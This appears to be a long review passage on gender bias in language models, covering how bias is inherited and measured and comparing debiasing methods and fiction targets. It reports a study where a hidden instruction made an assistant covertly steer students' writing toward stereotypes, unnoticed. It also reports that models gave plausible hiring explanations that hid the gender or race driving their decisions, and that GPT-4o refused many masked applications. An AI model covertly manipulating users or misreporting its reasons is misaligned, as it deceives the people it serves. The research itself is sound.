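Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. To make training data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write out reasoning, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to invent conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, the share of women was higher than in the workforce by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Olmo 3 could have learned this pattern from models like these.

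The explanation fits the timing, because such text enters partly through the example answers for SFT. But nobody has counted the women and men in Olmo 3's model-written text, and a model is unlikely to learn whether gardeners are women or men from quiz questions and tool use. The explanation would also account only for how the excess of women spreads, since some earlier model must have acquired it in another way.

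### Deliberate policy or side effect?

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models to write more women to correct a historical imbalance, though they say the excess may be unintentional. Their evidence is the contrast with GPT-2 XL, whose stories were mostly male. Even if post-training caused the entire difference, that contrast would not show the developers' motive.

Researchers cannot tell from a model's output alone whether its developers intended it to write more women. Suppose one company tells its raters to reward stories about female engineers, a second company's raters happen to like such stories, and a third company trains on text from the first company's model. All three models could write the same share of female engineers, although only the first company had a policy. To establish intent, researchers would need the instructions to raters, the training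 data or the developers' account of their decisions.

Olmo 3's developers describe their work in detail, and they list their aims as long-context reasoning, tool use, coding, following instructions, general chat and knowledge recall. They don't list gender balance, yet the share of women in the model's writing rose. This suggests that the share can rise without a deliberate policy, although Olmo 3 may have inherited the effects of another company's policy through model-written text.

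A policy of countering stereotypes should also have raised the share of women among engineers and lowered it among nurses. But in the first OLMo, Thaler and colleagues found that training made healthcare support jobs more stereotyped. They went from nearly balanced in the base model to a score of 0.37 in the Instruct model, which implies about 87% women. A cruder policy, such as rewarding female characters wherever they appear, would still fit this result.

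The excess could instead be a side effect of training assistants to be polite and supportive. If warm text is more often about women, a model that learns a warm tone may also write about women more often. There is little evidence for this. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, the stories became less positive as the share of women rose, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. It does not rule the idea out, because the prompt asked for the person's challenges, and a story can describe hardship gently. Researchers could test the idea by fine-tuning a base model on polite answers that mention no people, then counting the women in its stories.

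In Olmo 3, the shift toward women seems most likely to come from the example answers used in SFT, whether people or models wrote them. The main evidence is when the shift appeared, and nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing those answers and retraining the model.

### Why two base models disagree

Olmo 3's base model already wrote about more women than the US workforce contains in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. But the first OLMo's base model wrote about too few women in most of them. If the newer result is right, post-training enlarged an existing excess of women in Olmo 3.

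The choice of jobs probably explains little of this skew. Gadhia and colleagues picked some of their 15 occupations because the base model portrayed a mostly male job as female, so that set may exaggerate the skew. But they chose the 84 mainly because the job titles appear often in the fine-tuning data, and nearly all of those also skewed female.

The prompts are a more plausible reason. Thaler and colleagues used short openings about someone at work. Gadhia and colleagues used an introduction to a personal narrative about someone's background, aspirations and challenges, with a note that missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity" would be filled in. A base model continues a text the way similar texts continue. A passage that mentions gender and ethnicity may resemble a writing exercise or an article about diversity, where female plumbers are more common than in ordinary writing about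 plumbing.

The two studies also counted differently. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts that had no gendered words, which would exclude many first-person stories. With the newer prompts, 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, even when the prompt stated a gender.

Training data could matter just as much. Before its post-training began, Olmo 3 had trained on instruction examples, including some from an earlier model's fine-tuning set, and on text written by GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5. If assistant-style text raises the share of women in a model's output, the "base" version that Gadhia and colleagues started from may already reflect some of that rise. Their odds ratios would then understate the total effect of such text.

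Both models are public, so researchers could test these explanations fairly easily by giving each base model both sets of prompts. They could also test the versions of Olmo 3 saved before instruction data was added to its training. If those versions wrote mostly about men when given the same prompt, the instruction data would be the more likely cause.

### Does post-training remove the associations?

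The order of occupations survives post-training, which suggests that post-training does not erase what a model has learned about gender and work. Psychologists similarly distinguish people's stated beliefs from their automatic associations. Someone may sincerely endorse equality and still pair "woman" with "family" faster than with "career" in the Implicit Association Test.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted that test for chatbots in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published in *PNAS*. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on ordinary bias tests. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then gave eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each word. The study covered 21 stereotypes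 and used 33,600 prompts.

In one list of school subjects, GPT-4 put "girl" after seven words, five of them from the arts and humanities. It put "boy" after the other seven, five of them from science and mathematics. The bias score adds the stereotypical share for each label and subtracts one:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. All eight models associated boys with science. On average, they also paired women with home and with words suggesting a lack of power.

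Bai and colleagues then tested whether such associations affect decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to suggest Julia for the wedding workshop. The bias was weaker when a question did not force a comparison. When the question covered only one subject, GPT-4's answer was yes to female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

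GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. But for this analysis GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have matched its decision to the list it had just written, which would exaggerate the link. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists, a limitation that Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

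A more basic objection is that the test may measure knowledge of a stereotype rather than a tendency to act on it. When a model is asked to put "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office", there is no correct answer, and the stereotype is the most obvious pattern to follow. A model with no associations at all would be unable to say that most carpenters are men, and Bai and colleagues say it might also be unable to recognise stereotypes. They also warn against comparing the scores directly with human ones.

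All eight models had already been through post-training, so the study cannot show how it affected the associations, which may have been stronger before. Later work suggests that the result also depends on how a model answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning can lower this kind of bias. The paper adds that researchers have long disputed what the original test measures, even in people.

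### How much reasoning a stereotype-breaking task takes

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much a model reasons before it answers. They counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, instead of measuring reaction times.

Five models each received a rule for sorting names, then a name to sort, such as "Steve". In one condition the rule matched the stereotype, with men in "career" and women in "family", and in the other it was reversed. Three of the ten tests were about gender, and each of the three commercial models answered 12,920 prompts.

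Four of the models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, used more tokens in all three gender tests when the rule went against the stereotype. Across all ten tests, o3-mini used 53% more on average. In the gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used about 48 to 67 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It often discussed bias in its reasoning, and sometimes named the Implicit Association Test. Lee and Lai attribute Claude's different pattern to Anthropic's safety training, which is plausible, but they did not compare versions of Claude with and without that training.

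Extra reasoning is not in itself unfair treatment, since the model may still reach the right answer. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the effect may reflect how unusual an instruction is, whether or not it concerns people. Unlike human participants, the models were under no time pressure, and the content of their reasoning did not readily explain the difference. The token counts for o3-mini were imprecise because they came only in multiples of 64, but Lee and Lai argue that this affects both conditions equally.

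Claude's reversal is the most informative result on whether training removes a stereotype. It suggests that training can change how a model responds to a stereotype. But Claude must still have distinguished the stereotypical rule from the reversed one to respond to them differently, so the association was still available to the model even though its effect had changed direction.

Neither study compares a base model with its finished version. Olmo 3 would allow that comparison. Researchers could, for instance, measure how strongly each version's word probabilities link "engineer" with "he" in the same sentences, then count how many of the engineers in each version's stories are women. If the share of women rose while the link stayed equally strong, post-training would have changed what the model writes without weakening its association of engineers with men.

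## Which methods change the output, and what do they leave unchanged?

Most methods change the behaviour they target but leave related behaviour mostly unchanged. Instructions in the prompt are the easiest method to apply but among the least reliable. Hiding names helps only if nothing else reveals the person's gender. Editing a model's internal calculations has reduced hiring gaps more consistently, but it has also changed how many candidates some models accept.

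### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

The best-known early remedy dates from before chatbots. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, treated gender as a direction in the space of word embeddings. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", did the same for nine other pairs, such as "mother" and "father", and found that a single direction, g, captured most of what the ten differences had in common. To remove this direction from a word's vector v, they computed:

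v′ = v − (v·g)g

The dot product v·g measures how far the word's vector extends along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that component. The method then rescales the result to a length of one.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions instead of 300. Let g be (1, 0), with positive numbers leaning female, and let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8). Then v·g is 0.6, so v′ is (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6), and similarity is measured by the dot product. Before the change, the similarity of "nurse" was 0.96 to "she" and 0 to "he". Afterwards it is 0.6 to both.

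Bolukbasi and colleagues' method leaves words such as "queen" and "father" unchanged because they are gendered by definition. The researchers picked 218 such words using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, for a total of 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million. To test the result, they had the software generate 150 analogies based on "she" and "he", and asked ten people to judge each one. The share that most judges considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

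Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender pattern remained after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words then predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. Guessing would give 50% in both tests.

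Some of this grouping reflects ordinary meaning. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful embedding would place close together. The result for professions is harder to explain this way, because the correlation between a profession's original leaning and the number of male-leaning words near it fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the method mostly hides bias. They also warned, without testing it, that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from the remaining cues.

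### Swapping gendered words in the training text

A developer can also change the text before training the model on it. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes the standard method, counterfactual data augmentation. Software finds sentences with gendered words and adds a copy of each with the genders swapped, so a corpus containing "he is a software developer" will also contain "she is a software developer". In a one-sided version, the new sentence replaces the old one, which keeps the corpus the same size.

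Swapping every gendered word can make true sentences false. For example, "In 1969 he became the first person to walk on the Moon" becomes false if "he" is changed to "she". According to *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023), early work avoided some of these errors by leaving out passages that linked the gendered word to a proper name. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains that in languages with grammatical gender, the software must also find and change every word that agrees with the person. The paper's rough shortcut was to swap the words in English and translate the new sentences by machine.

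*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often swapping goes wrong in realistic text, using a 50-million-token sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia in which about 28% of the gendered words were female. A more careful version of the method skipped sentences with historical or political content, used a language model to choose most of the replacement words, and checked the resulting text for grammar and factual accuracy.

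| | Sentences changed | Female share of gendered words afterwards | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain swapping | 190,000 | about 38% | 40% |
| Careful swapping | 80,000 | about 42% | 77% |

The female shares are calculated from the paper's imbalance scores. The last column is based on one person's judgments of 100 sentences. Leaving a sentence unchanged could count as correct, so 77% is not the share of new sentences that were sound.

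In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether swapping pronouns in training data changes a model. They repeated a short stretch of pretraining from saved early versions of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. In documents that mentioned a stereotyped job, they changed all the pronouns that fitted the stereotype to the other gender. They compared the result with a model retrained on the original documents, using WinoBias sentences in which the model had followed the stereotype. Bias fell in both model sizes, for jobs stereotyped as male and those stereotyped as female.

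This is causal evidence that pronouns near a job title help create the bias. But the swaps only partly removed the bias, so other text must also contribute. The experiment covered only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, so the effect might fade over the rest of pretraining.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most researchers fine-tune an existing model on altered text instead of retraining it from scratch. The usual test compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Görge and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on any new text may change a bias score, so this comparison mixes the effect of the alterations with the effect of fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned one copy of each of three models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the swapped text and a second copy on unaltered text.

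Models trained on swapped text often looked less biased than the original models, but much of the improvement shrank or disappeared when they were compared with copies trained on unaltered text. For one Llama model, the copy trained on unaltered text scored better than both versions trained on swapped text on two bias benchmarks. Fine-tuning also lowered the two Llama models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by 3.5 and 6.4 percentage points.

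In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such losses by having a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context. They also discarded the sentences that were most ambiguous to the smaller model. They report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability in five models, the largest with about a billion parameters. But they did not compare these models with one fine-tuned on unaltered text, so part of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning itself.

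To raise the share of women among fictional plumbers through preference training, a developer could offer two stories that differ only in the plumber's gender and mark the one about a woman as better. The mathematics of DPO shows why this could easily overshoot. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, then:

new odds of a woman = old odds × (share of pairs in which the woman's story wins / share in which the man's wins)^(1/β)

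The setting β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If each gender wins half the pairs, the odds multiplier is 1 and the original skew stays. If women's stories win 60% of the pairs and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A job that started at 5% women would end at 75%, and one that started at 50% would end at 98%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a mild preference can produce a large excess of women. The jobs would still rank in the same order by share of women, because all their odds are multiplied by the same number.

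Olmo 3 ended up with a similar combination, although most of its shift came before preference training. To change the order, a developer would need different preferences for different jobs, such as favouring women among plumbers and men among nurses.

### Instructions in the prompt

An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot retrain it, but can tell it to ignore gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese hiring study, tested this instruction and also tested hiding candidates' names. The researchers took 60 real, anonymised American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They submitted each résumé for a high-status and a low-status job in its field, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse. Each application appeared under 12 women's and 12 men's first names, always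 with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 under three conditions, for 43,200 queries in all.

With the names visible and no special instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher on average. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though men hold most management posts in Japan. The models were then instructed, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap fell only to 0.14 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

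The instruction may still help, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight increase in the gap to a reduction of 0.07 points, about two fifths of the original gap. Measured in standard deviations, the gap narrowed for GPT-4o (from 0.38 to 0.29), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31 to 0.24) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.15 to 0.08), but widened for Llama 3.3 70B (0.07 to 0.13). The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction. Gerszberg and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from prompting in older models.

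Some earlier studies found that such instructions nearly eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suggest that those tests were too simple. They gave models real information technology résumés with one of four anti-bias instructions, then added a job location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The table averages their results over the four instructions.

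| Interview rate, women minus men | Simple prompt | With company details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.1 points | +4.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.7 points | +2.6 points |
| GPT-4o | +3.8 points | +6.1 points |

The models favoured women about as strongly after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages of Meta's page that praise varied backgrounds and might have encouraged the preference. The largest gender gap in the study, 14 points, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt asked for brief reasoning and only the top 10% of candidates. That prompt also included the longest of the four anti-bias instructions, which explicitly warned against favouring any group. Every test included one of these instructions, so the study does not show how large the gaps would have been without one.

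### Hiding names and gender

An employer can remove a name instead of telling a model to ignore it. In the Japanese study, a privacy filter replaced every name with a placeholder, and the gap between women and men almost disappeared.

Masking the name had to remove the gap, because the name was the only difference between the two versions. Without it, the model received identical text twice, so any remaining gap was noise, as the researchers acknowledge. That noise was considerable, with about 17% of the identical pairs receiving different scores even at temperature 0. The result confirms that the models were reacting to the name, but it cannot show how well masking works on applications that contain other clues to gender.

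Real applications often contain clues to gender besides an explicit label. In Rozado's experiment, most of the preference for women remained when the gender field was removed but the names were left in. Karvonen and Marks tested a subtler clue, to race rather than gender, by adding a line about a college alumni group to résumés without names. Models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones by up to 7.6 points. Membership of a women's college or a fraternity could reveal gender in the same way. Masking also leaves a résumé's wording unchanged, including the gendered descriptions that affected pay estimates in Keita and colleagues' study.

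The filter also caused GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the applications that contained the placeholder, so the study excluded the model from this comparison. An employer might avoid these refusals by using a neutral label such as "Candidate 12", though the researchers did not test one.

Masking gender suits some documents better than others. An employer rarely needs to know an applicant's gender, but a doctor's note about a pregnancy makes little sense with the patient's gender removed.

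### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks also tried a newer method similar to the word-vector one. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran prompts about women and men through a model and averaged the activations for each gender. They then scaled the difference between the two averages to get a gender direction u for each layer. They found a race direction in the same way.

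Bolukbasi and colleagues set a word's gender component to zero. Karvonen and Marks set it to the midpoint between the two averages, b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if men average 2 along the direction and women average 6, the edit sets everyone to 4. Setting everyone to 0 would fall outside the usual range, and in early tests it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit applies to every token in every layer while the model runs, and requires no retraining.

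The next table shows the gender gap in interview rates before and after the edit. In the second setting, the prompt included a description of General Motors and an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates. Positive numbers mean a higher interview rate for women, and each figure is again an average over four anti-bias instructions.

| | Meta, before | Meta, after | General Motors, before | General Motors, after |
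|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.3 | −0.5 | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.8 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +0.7 |

The gaps shrank in every case except the one that was already close to zero. The edit also reduced the racial gap that came from college names, even though the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of simple prompts. This suggests that the edit can reduce bias from clues that masking misses, at least for race.

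The averages hide some cases in which an instruction widened the gap. With the Meta description and one of the instructions, Gemma 3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, a gap of half a point in favour of women became 3.2 points in favour of men. Each of these figures is based on only about 220 decisions per gender, so chance may explain part of the changes.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. That model also became more lenient, and its acceptance rate with the Meta description rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But closing the gap between groups cannot by itself explain a rate of 67%, because before the edit Gemma 3 12B accepted only about 59% of Black candidates, the group it favoured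 most.

The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer could apply it to an open model such as Gemma but not to GPT-4o. It is not meant to remove everything the model associates with gender. Karvonen and Marks note that an edited model might still link nurses with caregiving. They did not test whether an edited model would write different stories.

### Avoiding gender

A developer can also train a model to leave gender out, for example by writing "firefighter" for "fireman" and "they" for "he". Görge and colleagues examined a version of their corpus that other researchers had rewritten this way. It contained fewer gendered words, but about 64% of the rest were male, down from about 72%. Neutral wording can therefore reduce gendered references but leave most of the imbalance among those that remain, as in the stories about animals, where "he" was still far more common than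 "she".

Other software may undo the change, as GPT-4o often did when it rewrote neutral texts. Grammar checkers can also handle singular "they" poorly, so *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* added sentences containing it to one checker's training data. Neutral wording is harder to achieve in languages with grammatical gender.

### Letting the user choose

If a request leaves gender open, the software can leave the choice to the user. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so an English translation has to add information. Google Translate and some other tools show both feminine and masculine versions of certain short sentences. A chatbot could ask whether the engineer in a story should be a woman or a man, or state its assumption and offer to change it.

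Translation systems can support this with gender tags, labels that specify which form to produce. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* calls tagging a flexible way to control the output, but notes that it does not in itself remove bias. If a user supplies no tag and the tool shows only one answer, the system produces the same default form as before.

Showing every version soon becomes impractical, because the number of versions doubles with each person of unknown gender and reaches 32 with five people. Asking the user takes time, and many people who want a story about an engineer would rather have the story than a question. Models may also fail to detect when a question is needed, just as their answers rarely mentioned the ambiguity in Kotek, Dockum and Sun's pronoun test.

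These designs suit translation and fiction, where the user can reasonably decide. They don't help with hiring, and they could make advice worse. A chatbot that asked for the user's gender before suggesting a salary would collect the information that leads current models to suggest less for women.

### What a user can see

The methods also differ in whether the people affected can tell that someone has applied them.

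| Method | What it changes | Evidence | What remains | Can a user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing word vectors | Representations of words | Stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6% | Groupings of "male" and "female" words | No |
| Swapping words | Training text | Less pronoun bias in early training | False sentences and other clues in the text | Only if the developer publishes the text |
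| Fine-tuning on swapped text | The trained model | Mixed; gains often shrink against a proper control | Much of the original bias | No |
| Preference training | The trained model | Mostly indirect | Probably the order of occupations | No |
| Prompt instruction | The request | Good in simple tests, unreliable in detailed ones | Often most of the gap | Only if the user can read the full prompt |
| Hiding names | The document | Removes the gap if the name is the only clue | Colleges, wording and other clues | Yes, if the user sees the masked document |
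| Editing activations | Calculations inside the model | Largest average gender gap fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points | Some gaps; effect on stories unknown | No |
| Neutral wording | The text produced | Modest change in one rewritten corpus | Imbalance among the remaining gendered words | Partly |
| Showing both forms or asking | Who chooses | Little direct evidence on bias | The default when nobody chooses | Yes |

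Asking the model to explain its decisions does not reveal a hidden gap. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned either. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, citing her strong technical background and his lack of experience with modern technology. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so to find out whether a remedy had worked, an employer would have to change only the applicant's apparent race or gender and compare the decisions, using the complete system with its real prompts and documents.

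## Should the output be corrected, and toward which target?

The usual argument for correction is that biased output harms people, and the evidence for this is moderate. Experiments show that a biased writing assistant can change what people write, and that skewed image results can change what they believe about a job. But most of the measured effects are small or short-term, and none of these experiments tested the effect of reading ordinary chatbot stories. Even someone convinced of the harm has to choose a target, and the best choice depends on whether the model is inventing a character, guessing about a real person or making a decision.

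### Effects on what people write

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students write a career plan for an invented undergraduate, based on a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers randomly assigned 40 students to work without AI, 41 to use Llama 3.3 70B with a neutral prompt, and 42 to use the same model with a hidden instruction to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. Students with an assistant had to consult it at least three times but wrote the final text themselves.

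The table shows the average share of agentic sentences in the essays. A recommended job counted as stereotypical if more than 60% of US workers in that job share the undergraduate's gender.

| | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Gap | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 63% | 12 points | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 3 points | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 24 points | 71% |

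The biased assistant mainly changed the essays about women. Students using it recommended a mostly female job in 70% of those essays, compared with 15% for students using the neutral assistant. None of the 42 students reported noticing anything unusual.

Because the students were randomly assigned to assistants, the experiment is good evidence that a strongly biased assistant can change what people write. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, since the researchers built the bias in. When the biased model wrote essays alone, it chose a stereotypical job 74% of the time, so the students largely passed on its suggestions. Accepting a suggestion in an assignment doesn't necessarily mean that someone has changed their mind about women.

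Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping. But the difference in job recommendations between the neutral group and the group without AI could easily be chance, and the gap in agentic sentences shrank mostly because the essays about men became less agentic. People who used the neutral assistant recommended jobs held mostly by men to about 60% of both women and men.

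In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) tested how single-word suggestions on a phone keyboard influence the stories people write. They analysed 2,865 short stories by 414 people, most of whom saw suggestions that either fitted a stereotype or went against it. Without suggestions, male presidents outnumbered female ones by about 15 to 1. When the keyboard always suggested a woman, the ratio fell to 2.4 to 1. For doctors, it fell from 6.3 to 1.2. Suggestions that fitted the stereotype made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already writing mostly stereotypical characters.

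A corrected model can therefore change what people write, but by less than its own output changes, because they often overrule it.

### Effects on what people believe

Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans what percentage of the people in various jobs are women. Two weeks later they showed the same people image results with an altered gender balance and asked again. Going from results with no women to results with only women raised the estimate by about seven percentage points. A more realistic change of 30 points in the share of women shown would raise it by about two. The participants' first estimates were already fairly accurate, so the images could do little to correct them.

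The effect was much larger for jobs that people knew nothing about. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans sets of pictures of people in obscure trades such as peruker (a wigmaker). Some sets were 90% men and others were evenly split. Participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to work in the trade 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male sets and 58% of the time after seeing the balanced ones. When they then chose between a man and a woman for a job, the balanced pictures raised the share choosing the woman by about 24 percentage points.

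These participants had almost no other evidence, so relying on the pictures was not unreasonable. For a familiar job such as surgeon, the effect is probably closer to what Kay and colleagues found. The hiring choice was also hypothetical, and participants made it immediately after seeing the pictures.

Text may reinforce gender stereotypes less than images do. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 423 Americans, some of whom searched Google for pictures of occupations and others for written descriptions. Those who searched for pictures then associated the jobs more strongly with one gender than a control group did, while those who searched for text did not differ from the control group. One likely reason is that a written description can leave gender out, while a photograph of a person usually can't. A chatbot's story with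 a named main character usually conveys gender too, so the result doesn't show that such stories are harmless.

The claim that skewed stories change readers' beliefs over the long term is plausible but unproven. Researchers could settle much of the question by having several groups of people each read a dozen chatbot stories about surgeons, varying the share of women surgeons between groups, and asking the readers about surgeons a month later. The case for correcting hiring and salary advice is stronger because it doesn't depend on readers' beliefs. A model that rejects an applicant because of gender harms that applicant directly.

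### One story and a million stories

Suppose a user asks for a story about a surgeon, and the model makes the surgeon a man. The story isn't a claim about how many surgeons are men. The same story could come from a model that makes 25% of its surgeons women or from one that makes 90% of them women.

A million surgeon stories from one model form a distribution. If each story's surgeon has a 25% chance of being a woman, women will almost certainly make up between 24.8% and 25.2% of the surgeons. Training sets that share, whether or not anyone at the company that built the model thought about it. Novelists also have habits, but readers move from one novelist to another, while a popular chatbot repeats the same pattern to millions of people.

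Readers can notice the effect after only a few stories. If the model wrote 25% of its surgeons as women, about 24% of people who read five surgeon stories would see only men. At 50%, about 3% would. At 95%, about 77% would see only women.

### Five targets for a story about a surgeon

Suppose that a quarter of the surgeons in the user's country are women, and that 1,000 people ask for a story about a surgeon. The five main targets would give these results:

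| Target | Fictional surgeons who are women |
|---|---|
| Match the workforce | About 250 |
| Equal split across all characters | Any number, if other jobs make up the difference |
| Same chance of either gender in every job | About 500 |
| Leave gender out | None, and no men either |
| Follow the user's context | Depends on the requests |

**Matching the workforce** sets a target that people can agree on even when they disagree about politics. Someone who formed an impression of surgery from many such stories would be roughly right about its gender balance. Kay and colleagues call this target the "reality model" and expected it to have little effect on how highly people rate image results. The strongest objection is that today's workforce partly reflects past barriers, and a model that copies it may pass those barriers on to people choosing a career.

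Matching real-world proportions is harder when people write with the model's help. In the United States, 26.3% of detectives were women in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, it would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time. Even a keyboard that always suggested a woman left men in the majority, so no rate of suggestion would produce an equal split.

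**An equal split across all characters** reflects that about half of all people are women, and it would prevent a model from leaving either gender out of its fiction. But a model could meet this target by making 90% of its surgeons men and 90% of its nurses women, so the target would not correct the stereotyped ordering of occupations. The overall split would also depend on what users request, since a week of stories about engineers would change it.

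**Making men and women equally likely in every job** removes that ordering. The request didn't specify a gender, and under this rule the job title doesn't imply one. The main objection is that the rule ignores facts that a story may depend on. Half the surgeons on British warships in 1805 would be women, which would spoil a realistic historical novel. In a modern setting, half the mechanics would be women, which many readers would notice. Kay and colleagues found that people rated image results more highly when they fitted the stereotype. The researchers expected balanced results to get lower ratings at first.

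**Leaving gender out** avoids adding a fact that the user didn't ask for, and it excludes nobody. It works well in a paragraph about a surgeon's working day but becomes awkward in a long story about the surgeon's marriage. It can also leave the male default in place, because readers may supply a gender themselves. Before they saw any pictures, Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants mostly guessed that a member of an obscure trade was a man.

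**Following the user's context** puts the purpose of the story first. A parent may want a story for a daughter who hopes to become a surgeon, while a novelist may need a surgeon who fits a particular hospital in 1950. But many requests contain no such context, so the developer still needs a default. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, say that storytelling leaves open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They recommend letting people decide, for example by offering several options.

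Using context first removes much of the conflict between targets. The naval novel should usually have a male surgeon, and a user who asks what share of surgeons are women should get the workforce figure. A request for a story with no other context is harder. An equal split across all characters doesn't determine how often surgeons should be women, and neutral wording is impractical for many stories. The remaining options are to match the workforce or to make men and women equally likely in each job. Equal likelihood seems slightly easier to defend, because a fictional surgeon doesn't need to be typical. Someone who thinks everyday fiction should resemble the society around it could reasonably choose to match the workforce.

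### Do equal portrayals hide inequality?

One objection to equal portrayals is that, even if developers intend them to help women, they could make a real problem look solved. If half the surgeons in generated stories are women, readers may conclude that women no longer face barriers in surgery and lose interest in removing the ones that remain.

The standard reply is that fiction isn't meant to report facts. Crime novels contain far more murders than real towns do, and readers don't treat them as statistics. Likewise, a story about a female surgeon isn't a false statement about the workforce.

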